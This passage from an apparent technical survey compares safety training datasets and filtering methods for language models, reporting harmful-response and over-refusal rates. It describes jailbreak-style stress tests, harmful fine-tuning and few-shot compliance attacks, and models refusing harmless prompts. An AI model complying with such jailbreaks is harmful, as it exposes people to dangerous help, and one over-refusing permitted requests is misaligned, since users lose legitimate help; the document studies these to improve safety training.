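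A second grader, a large Qwen3 model, judged 99.7 percent of responses safe with the guard-only reward but only 86.5 percent with the hybrid reward, a drop that mostly doesn't appear in WildGuard's scores. Evidently, WildGuard accepts some responses that don't refuse but that the Qwen3 model judges unsafe.

The simplest way to use a quality score in rejection sampling is to apply the safety test first and then keep the best of the responses that pass. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) does this for documents that explain how to handle a prompt. A language model grades several candidates, and the pipeline keeps the passing candidate with the highest quality score. If none passes, it generates new candidates using feedback on the failed ones. A high quality score cannot make up for failing the safety test, but choosing the top score can still favor candidates that the grader overrated.

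Another option is to multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score. If both range from 0 to 1, a detailed but unsafe answer might score 0 × 1 = 0, a bare refusal 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and a safe alternative 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward of this form. Its helpfulness score also gives credit for indirect help, such as a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal. On harmful prompts, a score that measured only whether users got what they asked for would rank every refusal near the bottom.

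Developers can also score responses to harmful and harmless prompts differently. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a safety score for harmful prompts and a task-completion score for harmless and ambiguous ones, and reports a better balance between safety and refusal than with a single preference score. Latif and colleagues grade the usefulness of answers to harmless prompts and give zero to any response without a final answer, including an empty one. *AlphaAlign* (2025) adds a helpfulness reward to a safety reward that favors refusing malicious requests and penalizes refusing harmless ones. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) changes the definition of safety instead. Under its guidelines, a refusal scores 0 for harmlessness unless it offers something more, such as a useful next step, and only well-reasoned responses score 2 or 3.

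Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on selected refusals can also cause severe over-refusal. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals of political prompts, the average harmful-response rate on three general safety tests fell from 26.26 to 0.14 percent, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2 to 74 percent. All the training examples had passed the acceptance test, but none showed the model when to answer.

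Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers reduced over-refusal. The over-refusal rate was 15.2 percent with helpful answers from the SafeChain dataset, and 5.2 percent with the model's own answers to prompts from the same source, which the team had checked with a guard model. This supports using a model's own responses on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, although the harmful-response rate was slightly higher with the model's own answers and the two training sets did not match perfectly.

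## How all-safe selection rules drop the hardest prompts

A developer can sample several responses to each prompt and keep the prompt only if the guard model passes all of them. This gives cleaner data than accepting any response that passes, but it removes the prompts that most often elicit unsafe responses from the sampled model. SafeChain, a dataset that many later papers use for comparison, follows this rule.

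### How SafeChain selected its prompts

Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain in 2025 to give reasoning models safety examples with full reasoning traces. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, divided equally among four categories. R1-Distill-70B, which is larger than the R1-Distill models described above, wrote five responses to each prompt. The team kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then chose one of them at random. The final dataset has 40,000 examples.

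| Category | Sampled | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 12,500 | 8,591 | 31% |
| Harmful, disguised as a jailbreak | 12,500 | 9,297 | 26% |
| Harmless, plainly worded | 12,500 | 11,056 | 12% |
| Harmless, resembling a jailbreak | 12,500 | 11,056 | 12% |

Harmful prompts make up 71 percent of those dropped. The total is exactly 40,000 and the two harmless categories have identical counts, so the team may also have trimmed the set to a round number. If so, the rule removed fewer prompts than it would appear from the table.

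Harmless prompts can be lost even when none of their responses are unsafe. One false alarm among its five responses is enough to remove a prompt, so a false positive rate of 2.4 percent per response would account for the whole 12 percent loss.

### The probability of passing five times

Five responses to the same prompt are independent draws. If each passes with probability α, the acceptance rate, all five pass with probability α⁵ and at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − α)⁵.

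| Acceptance rate (α) | All five pass | At least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 59% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 67% |

Of 10,000 prompts with an acceptance rate of 0.2, the all-safe rule keeps about 3, while the looser rule keeps about 6,700.

The formula applies to a single prompt, so using a dataset's average α gives the wrong answer. On 60 StrongReject prompts, Jiang and colleagues found that 60.0 percent of R1-Distill-70B's responses were safe. If every prompt had an α of 0.6, only 8 percent of prompts would have all five responses safe, but 33.3 percent did, so some prompts must be much easier to answer safely than others.

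A simple mix of easy and hard prompts fits these numbers. Suppose the model always answers a third of the prompts safely and answers the rest safely 40 percent of the time. The average is still 60 percent, and about 34 percent of prompts get five safe answers out of five. But 98 percent of those prompts come from the easy third. The looser rule, which requires only one safe answer in five, would keep 92 percent of the harder prompts.

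There is still a good reason to use the all-safe rule: a guard model's mistakes accumulate on hard prompts. In the previous section's even mix of easy and hard prompts, the easy ones draw unsafe responses 5 percent of the time and the hard ones 95 percent. If the developer keeps one accepted response for every prompt where at least one of five responses passes, about 24 percent of the dataset is unsafe. The all-safe rule reduces this to 0.6 percent, but it drops almost all the hard prompts and 38 percent of the easy ones.

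### SafeChain's own results

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two R1-Distill models on SafeChain. For comparison, they trained on the same 40,000 prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5. The table shows their safety scores converted to harmful-response rates, along with accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding test.

| Model and training data | Harmful, StrongReject | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Coding accuracy |
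|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B, before training | 63.6% | 50.4% | 39.3% |
| with SafeChain | 46.6% | 38.8% | 39.6% |
| with GPT-3.5 answers | 4.8% | 3.2% | 14.5% |
| R1-Distill-8B, before training | 53.4% | 51.2% | 40.4% |
| with SafeChain | 37.7% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| with GPT-3.5 answers | 1.9% | 2.8% | 17.4% |

SafeChain reduced harmful responses by 12 to 17 percentage points without hurting coding, but the models still gave harmful responses to more than a third of the prompts. The missing hard prompts probably don't explain this, since training on GPT-3.5 answers to the same prompts brought the rate below 5 percent.

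That comparison is complicated by the fact that GPT-3.5 writes no reasoning trace, so its answers may have taught the models to stop reasoning. When the team forced the untrained R1-Distill-7B to skip its reasoning, only 0.3 percent of its StrongReject responses were harmful. Skipping reasoning could therefore explain much of the safety gain from GPT-3.5's answers and much of the damage to coding.

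### Applying the rule to a model's own responses

Lee and colleagues tested the five-sample rule while developing ThinkSafe, the method that adds a refusal instruction to harmful prompts. They had Qwen3-8B write five responses to each prompt without the instruction and kept only prompts with five safe responses. The trained model's combined safety score, where lower is better, was 21.3 percent, slightly worse than the 19.6 percent before training. With ThinkSafe, the score was 4.5 percent.

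The lemma in the previous section helps explain why the rule achieved so little. Learning the accepted responses to a prompt requires a change of −log α, which is 1.6 when α is 0.2 but only 0.1 when α is 0.9. The rule mostly keeps prompts with an α near 1, where the accepted responses are almost what the model would have written anyway, so training on them teaches the model very little about safety.

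Still, ThinkSafe's advantage could also come from its refusal instruction, so the experiment does not show how much the five-sample rule costs.

The loss should be smaller when a different model writes the responses, because α then depends on the teacher. R1-Distill-70B answered 60.0 percent of the StrongReject samples safely, while R1-Distill-7B answered only 35.3 percent safely. Many prompts that the larger model always handles safely are therefore still hard for the smaller one, so the smaller model can learn from SafeChain.

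### Why SafeChain made some models less safe

SafeChain's effect on StrongReject results was much worse for Qwen3 models. Lee and colleagues trained nine models on SafeChain, and the table compares the harmful-response rates with ThinkSafe's.

| Model | Before training | SafeChain | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.45% | 72.84% | 33.87% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.10% | 57.51% | 9.58% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.31% | 41.21% | 0.32% |
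| Qwen3-8B | 4.47% | 38.95% | 0.32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.19% | 46.65% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.11% | 46.65% | 0.32% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 82.11% | 76.68% | 74.12% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 63.58% | 54.63% | 41.85% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 53.99% | 46.33% | 26.52% |

Missing prompts cannot explain the rise for Qwen3-4B. ThinkSafe used prompts that had already passed SafeChain's selection, yet it made the same model safer. The main difference was where the responses came from.

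The teacher is a more likely cause. R1-Distill-70B gives harmful responses to 40 to 45 percent of StrongReject prompts, and the four larger Qwen3 models finished between 39 and 47 percent. All three R1-Distill models started above the teacher's rate and fell towards it. The students seem to have learned the teacher's approach to harmful requests, even though Llama Guard had passed every response they trained on. The two smallest Qwen3 models fit this explanation less well, since they finished well above the teacher's rate.

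Lee and colleagues list full-size R1 as SafeChain's teacher, but Jiang and colleagues say they used R1-Distill-70B. Which model was the teacher matters for the explanation because full-size R1 gave harmful responses to only 15.3 percent of StrongReject prompts in Jiang's tests.

The damage was also uneven. Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak, the source of SafeChain's prompts, fell from 43.00 to 39.65 percent. Training on one style of prompt may have done little to protect the model's existing refusals of other kinds of prompts.

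### UnsafeChain: putting hard prompts back

Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025), in *UnsafeChain*, reviewed nine earlier approaches to safety training and found that none deliberately selected hard prompts. They argue that a strong reasoning model may learn a safe way of reasoning from easy prompts and apply it to hard ones, but that a weaker model needs to see the hard prompts too. Their pipeline has four steps:

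1. R1-Distill-8B responds to prompts from six public datasets.
2. Llama Guard checks the responses, and the pipeline discards the safe ones.
3. GPT-4.1 writes a new reasoning trace and answer for each remaining prompt.
4. Llama Guard checks the new response, and the pipeline adds it to the dataset if it passes.

The resulting dataset has 13,604 training examples, 10,000 of which use WildJailbreak prompts. The others cover StrongReject, school mathematics, coding, factual questions and general safety conversations.

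Not all of these prompts were hard, since only 126 of the 213 StrongReject prompts had an unsafe response before GPT-4.1 replaced it. GPT-4.1's published instructions include the prompt but not the unsafe response, so it writes a new answer instead of correcting the old one. The examples therefore don't show a model recovering from an error, although Tomar and colleagues describe them that way.

The team trained three R1-Distill models on SafeChain, STAR-1, UnsafeChain and two 1,000-example subsets of UnsafeChain. One subset was random and the other contained only cases where the original response was unsafe or hallucinated. The table gives harmful-response rates, again converted from safety scores.

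| Training data | 1.5B, StrongReject | 7B, StrongReject | 8B, StrongReject | 1.5B, WildJailbreak | 7B, WildJailbreak | 8B, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 68.1% | 68.4% | 61.6% | 39.2% | 35.2% |
| SafeChain | 87.0% | 73.5% | 57.5% | 49.2% | 37.6% | 32.0% |
| STAR-1 | 96.0% | 69.0% | 52.0% | 63.6% | 34.8% | 32.4% |
| UnsafeChain, random 1,000 | 93.0% | 74.0% | 65.0% | 62.8% | 38.4% | 34.4% |
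| UnsafeChain, hard 1,000 | 91.0% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 64.8% | 38.0% | 26.4% |
| UnsafeChain, full | 52.0% | 42.0% | 51.0% | 35.2% | 25.2% | 22.8% |

The full dataset produced the safest model in every column. The paper's headline result of 21 wins in 36 settings compares the hard subset with STAR-1, according to the body of the paper, which also reports 14 losses and one tie. But the published scores for those two datasets show 15 wins, 17 losses and 4 ties. The full dataset did much better by the same count, with 25 wins against STAR-1 and 26 against SafeChain.

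Hard prompts may not explain those wins, because UnsafeChain also has a stronger teacher and a broader mix of prompts, and it has more than 13 times as many examples as STAR-1. Its training set also includes prompts from StrongReject, so that test is closer to UnsafeChain's training data than to SafeChain's.

The two small subsets provide a better test, because GPT-4.1 wrote the responses in both. Across four safety tests and three models, training on the hard subset gave better results than training on the random one in 8 comparisons, worse in 3 and the same in 1. Most differences were small, and the hard subset contained 126 StrongReject prompts, whereas a random one would have about 16. The largest gain outside StrongReject was on WildJailbreak, where R1-Distill-8B's rate was 26.4 percent with hard prompts and 34.4 percent with random ones. This is some evidence that hard prompts help,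 particularly for the model whose failures determined which prompts counted as hard.

### Reproducing SafeChain

Tomar and colleagues could not fully reproduce SafeChain's reported gains. In the original paper, R1-Distill-7B's safe-response rate on StrongReject rose from 36.4 to 53.4 percent, but in the reproduction it fell from 31.9 to 26.5 percent. R1-Distill-8B's rate rose from 31.6 to 42.5 percent in the reproduction, below the 62.3 percent in the original paper.

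The team used LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains a small number of added weights, while the original paper describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens instead of 8,192. They list differences in test prompts, hardware and Llama Guard settings as other possible causes.

The token limit could matter a great deal for reasoning models, which may reach it before they give an answer. The SafeChain-trained R1-Distill-7B solved 79.5 percent of grade-school mathematics problems in the original tests but 28.3 percent in the reproduction. If its reasoning was too long for the limit, some of UnsafeChain's wins on mathematics, coding and factual questions may reflect shorter responses.

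### An independent comparison at equal size

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,000 examples from each dataset and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the models' final answers to StrongReject prompts.

| Training data | R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 45.1% | 31.0% | 9.5% |
| SafeChain | 33.5% | 38.0% | 39.0% | 21.0% |
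| UnsafeChain | 30.0% | 27.0% | 44.0% | 7.5% |
| STAR-1 | 29.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

SafeChain again made both Qwen3 models less safe, so Lee's result holds beyond one team's setup. UnsafeChain beat SafeChain in all ten comparisons across five safety tests on the R1-Distill models, but in only four of ten on the Qwen3 models. This pattern makes sense if prompts that are hard for R1-Distill-8B are often not hard for Qwen3.

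STAR-1 is evidence against the view that hard prompts are essential. Its selection was very strict. From about 41,000 harmful prompts, its developers kept 2,368 examples that GPT-4o gave top marks on three criteria, then reduced these to a varied set of 1,000. Yet it beat UnsafeChain in 19 of the 20 comparisons. One likely reason is that all of its prompts are harmful, compared with about 45 percent of SafeChain's, so the same number of examples includes many more that show how to respond to harmful prompts. However, training on STAR-1 also increased over-refusal, from 16.8 to 42.0 percent on XSTest for R1-Distill-7B.

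### Training on recovery from unsafe reasoning

Zhu and colleagues' own method, AdvChain, trains a model to correct itself. They argue that a model trained only on perfect reasoning has no practice in correcting a bad step. To study this, they selected responses that began safely and ended in a harmful answer, and had GPT-4o score the harmfulness of each reasoning step from 1 to 5. Average scores rose from below 1.5 to above 4. Some rise was inevitable because of this selection, but the scores show that the reasoning often deteriorates step by step.

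In 800 of AdvChain's 1,000 examples, the reasoning starts to justify helping with a harmful request, then corrects the mistake and returns to a refusal. In the other 200, the reasoning starts toward refusing a harmless request, then corrects the misplaced concern and leads to an answer. Zhu and colleagues made the harmful-request examples by having a teacher model insert the error and its correction into STAR-1's existing traces.

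This makes STAR-1 a fairly close control. On StrongReject, AdvChain reduced R1-Distill-1.5B's harmful-response rate to 9.0 percent, compared with 29.5 percent for STAR-1. On Qwen3-4B, STAR-1 did slightly better. To test whether models could recover when they hadn't written the start of their reasoning, the team inserted a turn towards compliance into 150 safe traces and had each model continue. The table gives harmful-response rates on this test and over-refusal on XSTest.

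| Training data | Altered reasoning, R1-Distill-7B | Altered reasoning, Qwen3-4B | Over-refusal, R1-Distill-7B | Over-refusal, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 30.0% | 16.8% | 10.8% |
| SafeChain | 44.0% | 14.0% | 28.8% | 15.4% |
| UnsafeChain | 60.7% | 39.3% | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| STAR-1 | 54.7% | 12.7% | 42.0% | 26.8% |
| AdvChain | 9.3% | 8.7% | 18.0% | 12.5% |

UnsafeChain did worse than SafeChain here, which is consistent with UnsafeChain's examples containing no errors to recover from. AdvChain has a large advantage on R1-Distill-7B, but the test closely resembles its training data. Its lower over-refusal is harder to interpret because STAR-1 has no harmless prompts. Adding ordinary helpful answers to 200 harmless prompts might have reduced over-refusal about as much.

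A guard model that checks reasoning traces may flag the inserted temptation in a recovery example and delete the example, even though it was included for the correction. Checking only the answer would keep the example, but the fine-tuned model would then also learn to write the temptation. Zhu and colleagues checked only final answers for harm in their main tests, so it remains unclear whether AdvChain makes the reasoning itself less safe.

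Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to recover from flawed reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes RECAP, which starts the model's reasoning with unsafe text for harmful prompts and with overcautious text for harmless ones. The model earns a high reward only by overriding that text. The paper reports that the gains carry over to prompts without any inserted reasoning.

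*Self-ReSET* (2026) points out that a model's own mistakes are much more varied than a fixed set of bad beginnings and change during training. A model trained on a fixed set may therefore practise recovering from errors it no longer makes. A list of hard prompts based on one model's failures also becomes outdated as that model improves.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) does the opposite of the all-safe rule by selecting the examples with the highest misalignment scores. It found that reasoning models often recognize a harmful prompt and move toward refusing it, but then don't refuse. If the ability to refuse is already there, a small number of examples chosen from the model's worst failures may be enough to restore refusal.

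## Whether removing harmful content weakens recognition of harm

Handling harmful content involves at least three abilities, and filtering may affect them differently. The common objection that a model has to see harmful content to learn how to handle it may therefore apply to some of these abilities more than others. The table illustrates them with a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house.

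| Ability | What the model can do | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Tell that the user wants help with a crime | Sorting harmful from harmless text |
| Refusal | Decline, or suggest something legal | Harmful-response rate |
| Knowledge | Explain how to get past a lock | Exam questions on the subject |

Stated in full, the objection has four premises:

1. Filtering leaves the model with few examples of harm.
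2. A model that has seen few examples of harm is worse at recognizing it.
3. A model that is worse at recognizing harm is worse at refusing harmful requests.
4. Later training does not make up for the loss.

If all four claims are true, filtering makes a model less safe. Most of the evidence for them comes from pretraining, but developers who filter with a guard model usually do so in fine-tuning.

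### Safety examples in fine-tuning

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how many safety examples a model needs to learn to refuse. They took 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public SFT dataset, and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe replies. The harmful instructions began as questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot. GPT-3.5 reworded them as instructions and wrote the replies, most of which were refusals. The team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on each mix.

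Without the safety examples, the model followed most malicious instructions. The team read 50 of its responses and judged 44 unsafe. As few as 100 safety examples made responses less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. In the paper's headline result, safety examples make up 3 percent of the training data. General benchmark scores barely changed, but the model trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts.

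These examples belong in the lower left of the four-way table, so a filter that drops every harmful prompt would delete all of them and leave the developer with the mix that produced 44 unsafe responses out of 50. In Fang and colleagues' GR-SAP experiments, each model also gave fewer harmful responses when the training mix included GR-SAP's safety examples.

The safety examples in Bianchi's experiment probably taught refusal more than recognition. The team rewrote some harmful instructions as questions about the model's opinion. For example, an instruction to give a reason why violence against women is a migrant issue became a question about whether the model thought it was. Even the model trained without safety examples answered the opinion questions safely, but it still followed the instructions. Disagreeing with a hateful claim is not quite the same as classifying a request as harmful,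 but the model seems to have partly recognized what was wrong with these claims without having learned to refuse the instructions based on them. This matches the finding on reasoning models in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*.

The form of the prompt also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions. A filter that removes most harmful prompts of one form could therefore weaken refusals, even if many of another form remain.

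### Toxicity filtering in pretraining

The main evidence that filtering weakens classification comes from pretraining. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of the same text. They scored each document with the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on online comments, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text and tested it on four sets of examples.

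The table gives their results for C4, a large collection of web pages. The changes are relative to the model pretrained on all of C4. The top row shows the results of an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

| Pretraining data kept | Change in identifying toxicity | Change in generating toxicity | Score on DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.2% (inverse filter) | +1.4% | +15.6% | 85.7 |
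| 100% | 0 | 0 | 84.2 |
| 97.7% | −0.7% | 0 | 83.4 |
| 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% | 83.9 |
| 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% | 82.8 |
| 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% | 81.9 |
| 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% | 75.6 |

Heavier filtering reduced the models' toxicity much more than it reduced their ability to identify toxicity. Removing about a quarter of the data cut toxic generation by 35 percent and identification by less than 2 percent. Only the harshest filter greatly reduced identification, mostly on DynaHate, a dataset of deliberately difficult examples. On ToxiGen, another test of toxic language, the same filter lowered the score only from 91.1 to 90.2.

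Losing data probably does not explain the damage by itself. A separate filter for writing quality removed more than half of C4, yet identification improved by 1.8 percent. But some of the smaller differences may be noise, because the unfiltered model scored 91.2 on one of the four tests in the toxicity experiment and 93.1 on the same test in the quality experiment.

This is reasonable evidence that a model pretrained on little toxic text is worse at recognizing it. Every model had been fine-tuned on labeled toxicity data before the test, so the result also somewhat supports the premise that later training does not make up for the loss. Longpre and colleagues recommend the inverse filter to developers who mainly want to identify toxicity.

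Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to pretraining data instead of removing it. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25 percent of the data. They pretrained two copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on each mix. The models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text rose.

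To see why, the team trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. A probe is a simple linear classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's internal activations. With 25 percent 4chan text, the average probe was only about one percentage point more accurate at detecting toxicity, but more heads had especially accurate probes.

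Li and colleagues explain this with a measure they call entanglement. A model often represents a concept as a direction in its activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, then

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data had high entanglement. As it became more common, its entanglement fell toward the average for the other concepts, about 0.8. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text may store toxicity in a direction it shares with unrelated concepts, which would make toxicity harder to detect or suppress separately.

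To test whether better recognition of harm makes a model easier to control, the team applied several treatments to models pretrained with either no 4chan text or 10 percent 4chan text. Steering shifts the model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The table gives the toxicity of responses to ToxiGen prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

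| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The toxic text made the untreated model worse but improved every treated model. The benefit was large for steering and DPO but less than two points for SFT, the treatment most relevant here. Strong steering also made the model trained on 4chan text noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment therefore supports a link between recognition and control, but a weak one when the control comes from SFT.

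### Recognizing a subject without knowing it

Medical text gave a different result. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving related subjects such as biology. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since their models were too small to show much ability in truly dangerous subjects. They pretrained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and compared three filters:

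- **Document filtering** removes any document that a classifier labels medical.
- **Loss masking** keeps medical tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them.
- **Token removal** also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Token removal was very effective at eliminating knowledge. On medical text, the largest model trained with token removal performed only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. Models trained with either kind of filter scored close to chance on two medical exams.

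Yet these models could still recognize medical content. Linear probes separated medical from nonmedical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. The probes did worse on small models trained with token filtering, but the gap closed as model size increased.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalized poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

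Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the toxicity experiments. A model trained without medical terms can learn to refuse whenever a prompt contains unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder to detect this way because most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless text, so detection depends on how a person is using them.

Another test supports this explanation. Probes for distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, two subjects within medicine, performed worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one. The filtered models apparently represented that a text was medical but not what kind of medicine it was about.

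Many refusals depend on distinguishing harmful from harmless requests within the same subject. A model that refuses everything unfamiliar about poisons, for example, would also refuse a parent who asks which household products are poisonous. The medical experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse a whole subject it knows little about, but not that it can make this distinction within the subject.

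### Whether refusals last

Filtering pretraining data may also affect how well refusals survive later fine-tuning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text scored for harm from 0 to 5. They then taught the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned them again on grade-school mathematics. The mathematics data contained nothing harmful, but training on it still weakened the refusals.

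The table gives harmful-response rates after the mathematics training. Each row from the third onward adds another kind of text to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of text with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
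| Plus educational text about why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model five percentage points less safe. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model does not learn how to respond to unsafe patterns it has never seen. But their filter also removed a lot of ordinary information, so the lack of harmful examples may not fully explain the result.

The other rows show that a model can learn about harm without reading the original harmful text. In one example, a web page about postcards of lynchings becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Adding this kind of material reduced harmful responses by much more than filtering had increased them. Models may therefore need examples of harm, but careful descriptions can serve as those examples.

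Immediately after safety tuning, the standard model and the model with the full set of safety measures both had harmful-response rates near zero. The large differences appeared only after the mathematics training. Safety tuning can evidently make up for differences in pretraining at first, but the improvement may not last if someone fine-tunes the model again.

### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering seems to work best for removing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a classifier in the final stage of pretraining to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed.

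With the less strict filter, accuracy on difficult four-choice biothreat questions fell from 43.6 to 33.9 percent (guessing would give 25 percent). Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 45.7 to 44.7 percent. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat text. Earlier methods applied after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

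O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. Knowledge consists of precise facts from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents can leave a lasting gap. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as insulting people or trying to comply with harmful requests. It does not depend on precise facts, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text.

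To test this idea, they attacked two of Maini's models, one pretrained on unfiltered data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. It was much more vulnerable to prompts that included several examples of harmful compliance before the real request. These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from one pair of small models.

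Removing knowledge from a model also does not replace training it to refuse. The filtered models could use the missing biological information when a prompt supplied it, so a model that searches the web could find and use what its training data lacked. It would still need to recognize that the request was dangerous and refuse.

The distinction between knowledge and propensity is useful for guard models because their harm categories include both. Instructions for making a weapon contain knowledge, while harassment mostly reflects a propensity. Removing weapon instructions from an SFT dataset will probably not remove much knowledge from the model, since it may have learned the same facts in pretraining. The stronger reason to remove the instructions is that they train the model to comply with harmful requests.

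### Reading harmful text without learning to write it

A developer can keep harmful text in the training data and change what the model learns from it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, call their method SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier first marks each token as high-risk or low-risk. The model reads all the tokens, but it learns to predict only the low-risk ones in the usual way:

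loss = −Σ log p(low-risk token | earlier text) − Σ f(high-risk token | earlier text).

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a token, and f determines how training treats the high-risk tokens. The team tested two versions.

- **Masked SLUNG** sets f to 0, so high-risk tokens add nothing to the loss.
- **Unlikelihood SLUNG** sets f to log(1 − p), which penalizes the model for expecting high-risk tokens. If the model gives one a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.1, it is only about 0.1.

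Suppose a forum post contains an insult followed by a calm reply. Masked SLUNG trains the model to predict the reply but not the insult. Because the insult helps predict the reply, this training can still teach the model to represent what the insult means.

Wang and colleagues continued pretraining a late checkpoint of OLMo 1B on about 4 billion tokens. About 5 percent of these came from toxic Reddit documents, although many sentences in those documents were harmless. They measured recognition with a probe that separated toxic from harmless comments, and generation by scoring the toxicity of the models' continuations of 2,000 prompts.

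Both versions of SLUNG improved recognition of toxicity more than ordinary training on the same documents did, and the models' writing was much less toxic. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the improvement seems to require the toxic text. SLUNG also kept its advantage after SFT on 150,000 general instructions. The team did not test whether the models refused harmful requests, and it left resistance to jailbreaks for future work.

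They also tried SLUNG in fine-tuning on facts about fictitious authors, marking the authors' names as high-risk to see whether a model could learn the facts without learning to write the names.

| Training | Responses with an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% |

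The SLUNG models rarely wrote the names and gave roughly three quarters as many fully correct answers as the model with ordinary fine-tuning, so the method can work in fine-tuning. But most of their answers were not fully correct, and avoiding a short list of names is much easier than avoiding harmful advice, which can take many forms.

Ordinary SFT already masks the prompt this way, so a model fine-tuned on a refusal takes the harmful request as input but is trained to generate only the refusal.

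Masking is less useful for an example that ends with an unsafe response, because masking the whole response leaves no tokens for the model to learn from. The example would need safe text afterward, such as a correction or an explanation of what was wrong. AdvChain's recovery examples already have this structure. A developer could mask the drift toward compliance and train on the correction, which might teach recovery without teaching the model to write the unsafe step.

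Labeling harmful text is an older alternative to deleting it. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues added a toxicity score or a short description to each pretraining sample, so that a user could ask the model for nontoxic text by giving it the matching label. In Li and colleagues' tests, the descriptions reduced toxicity on ToxiGen from 41.40 to 18.99 but had almost no effect on a second set of prompts.

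### From pretraining to fine-tuning

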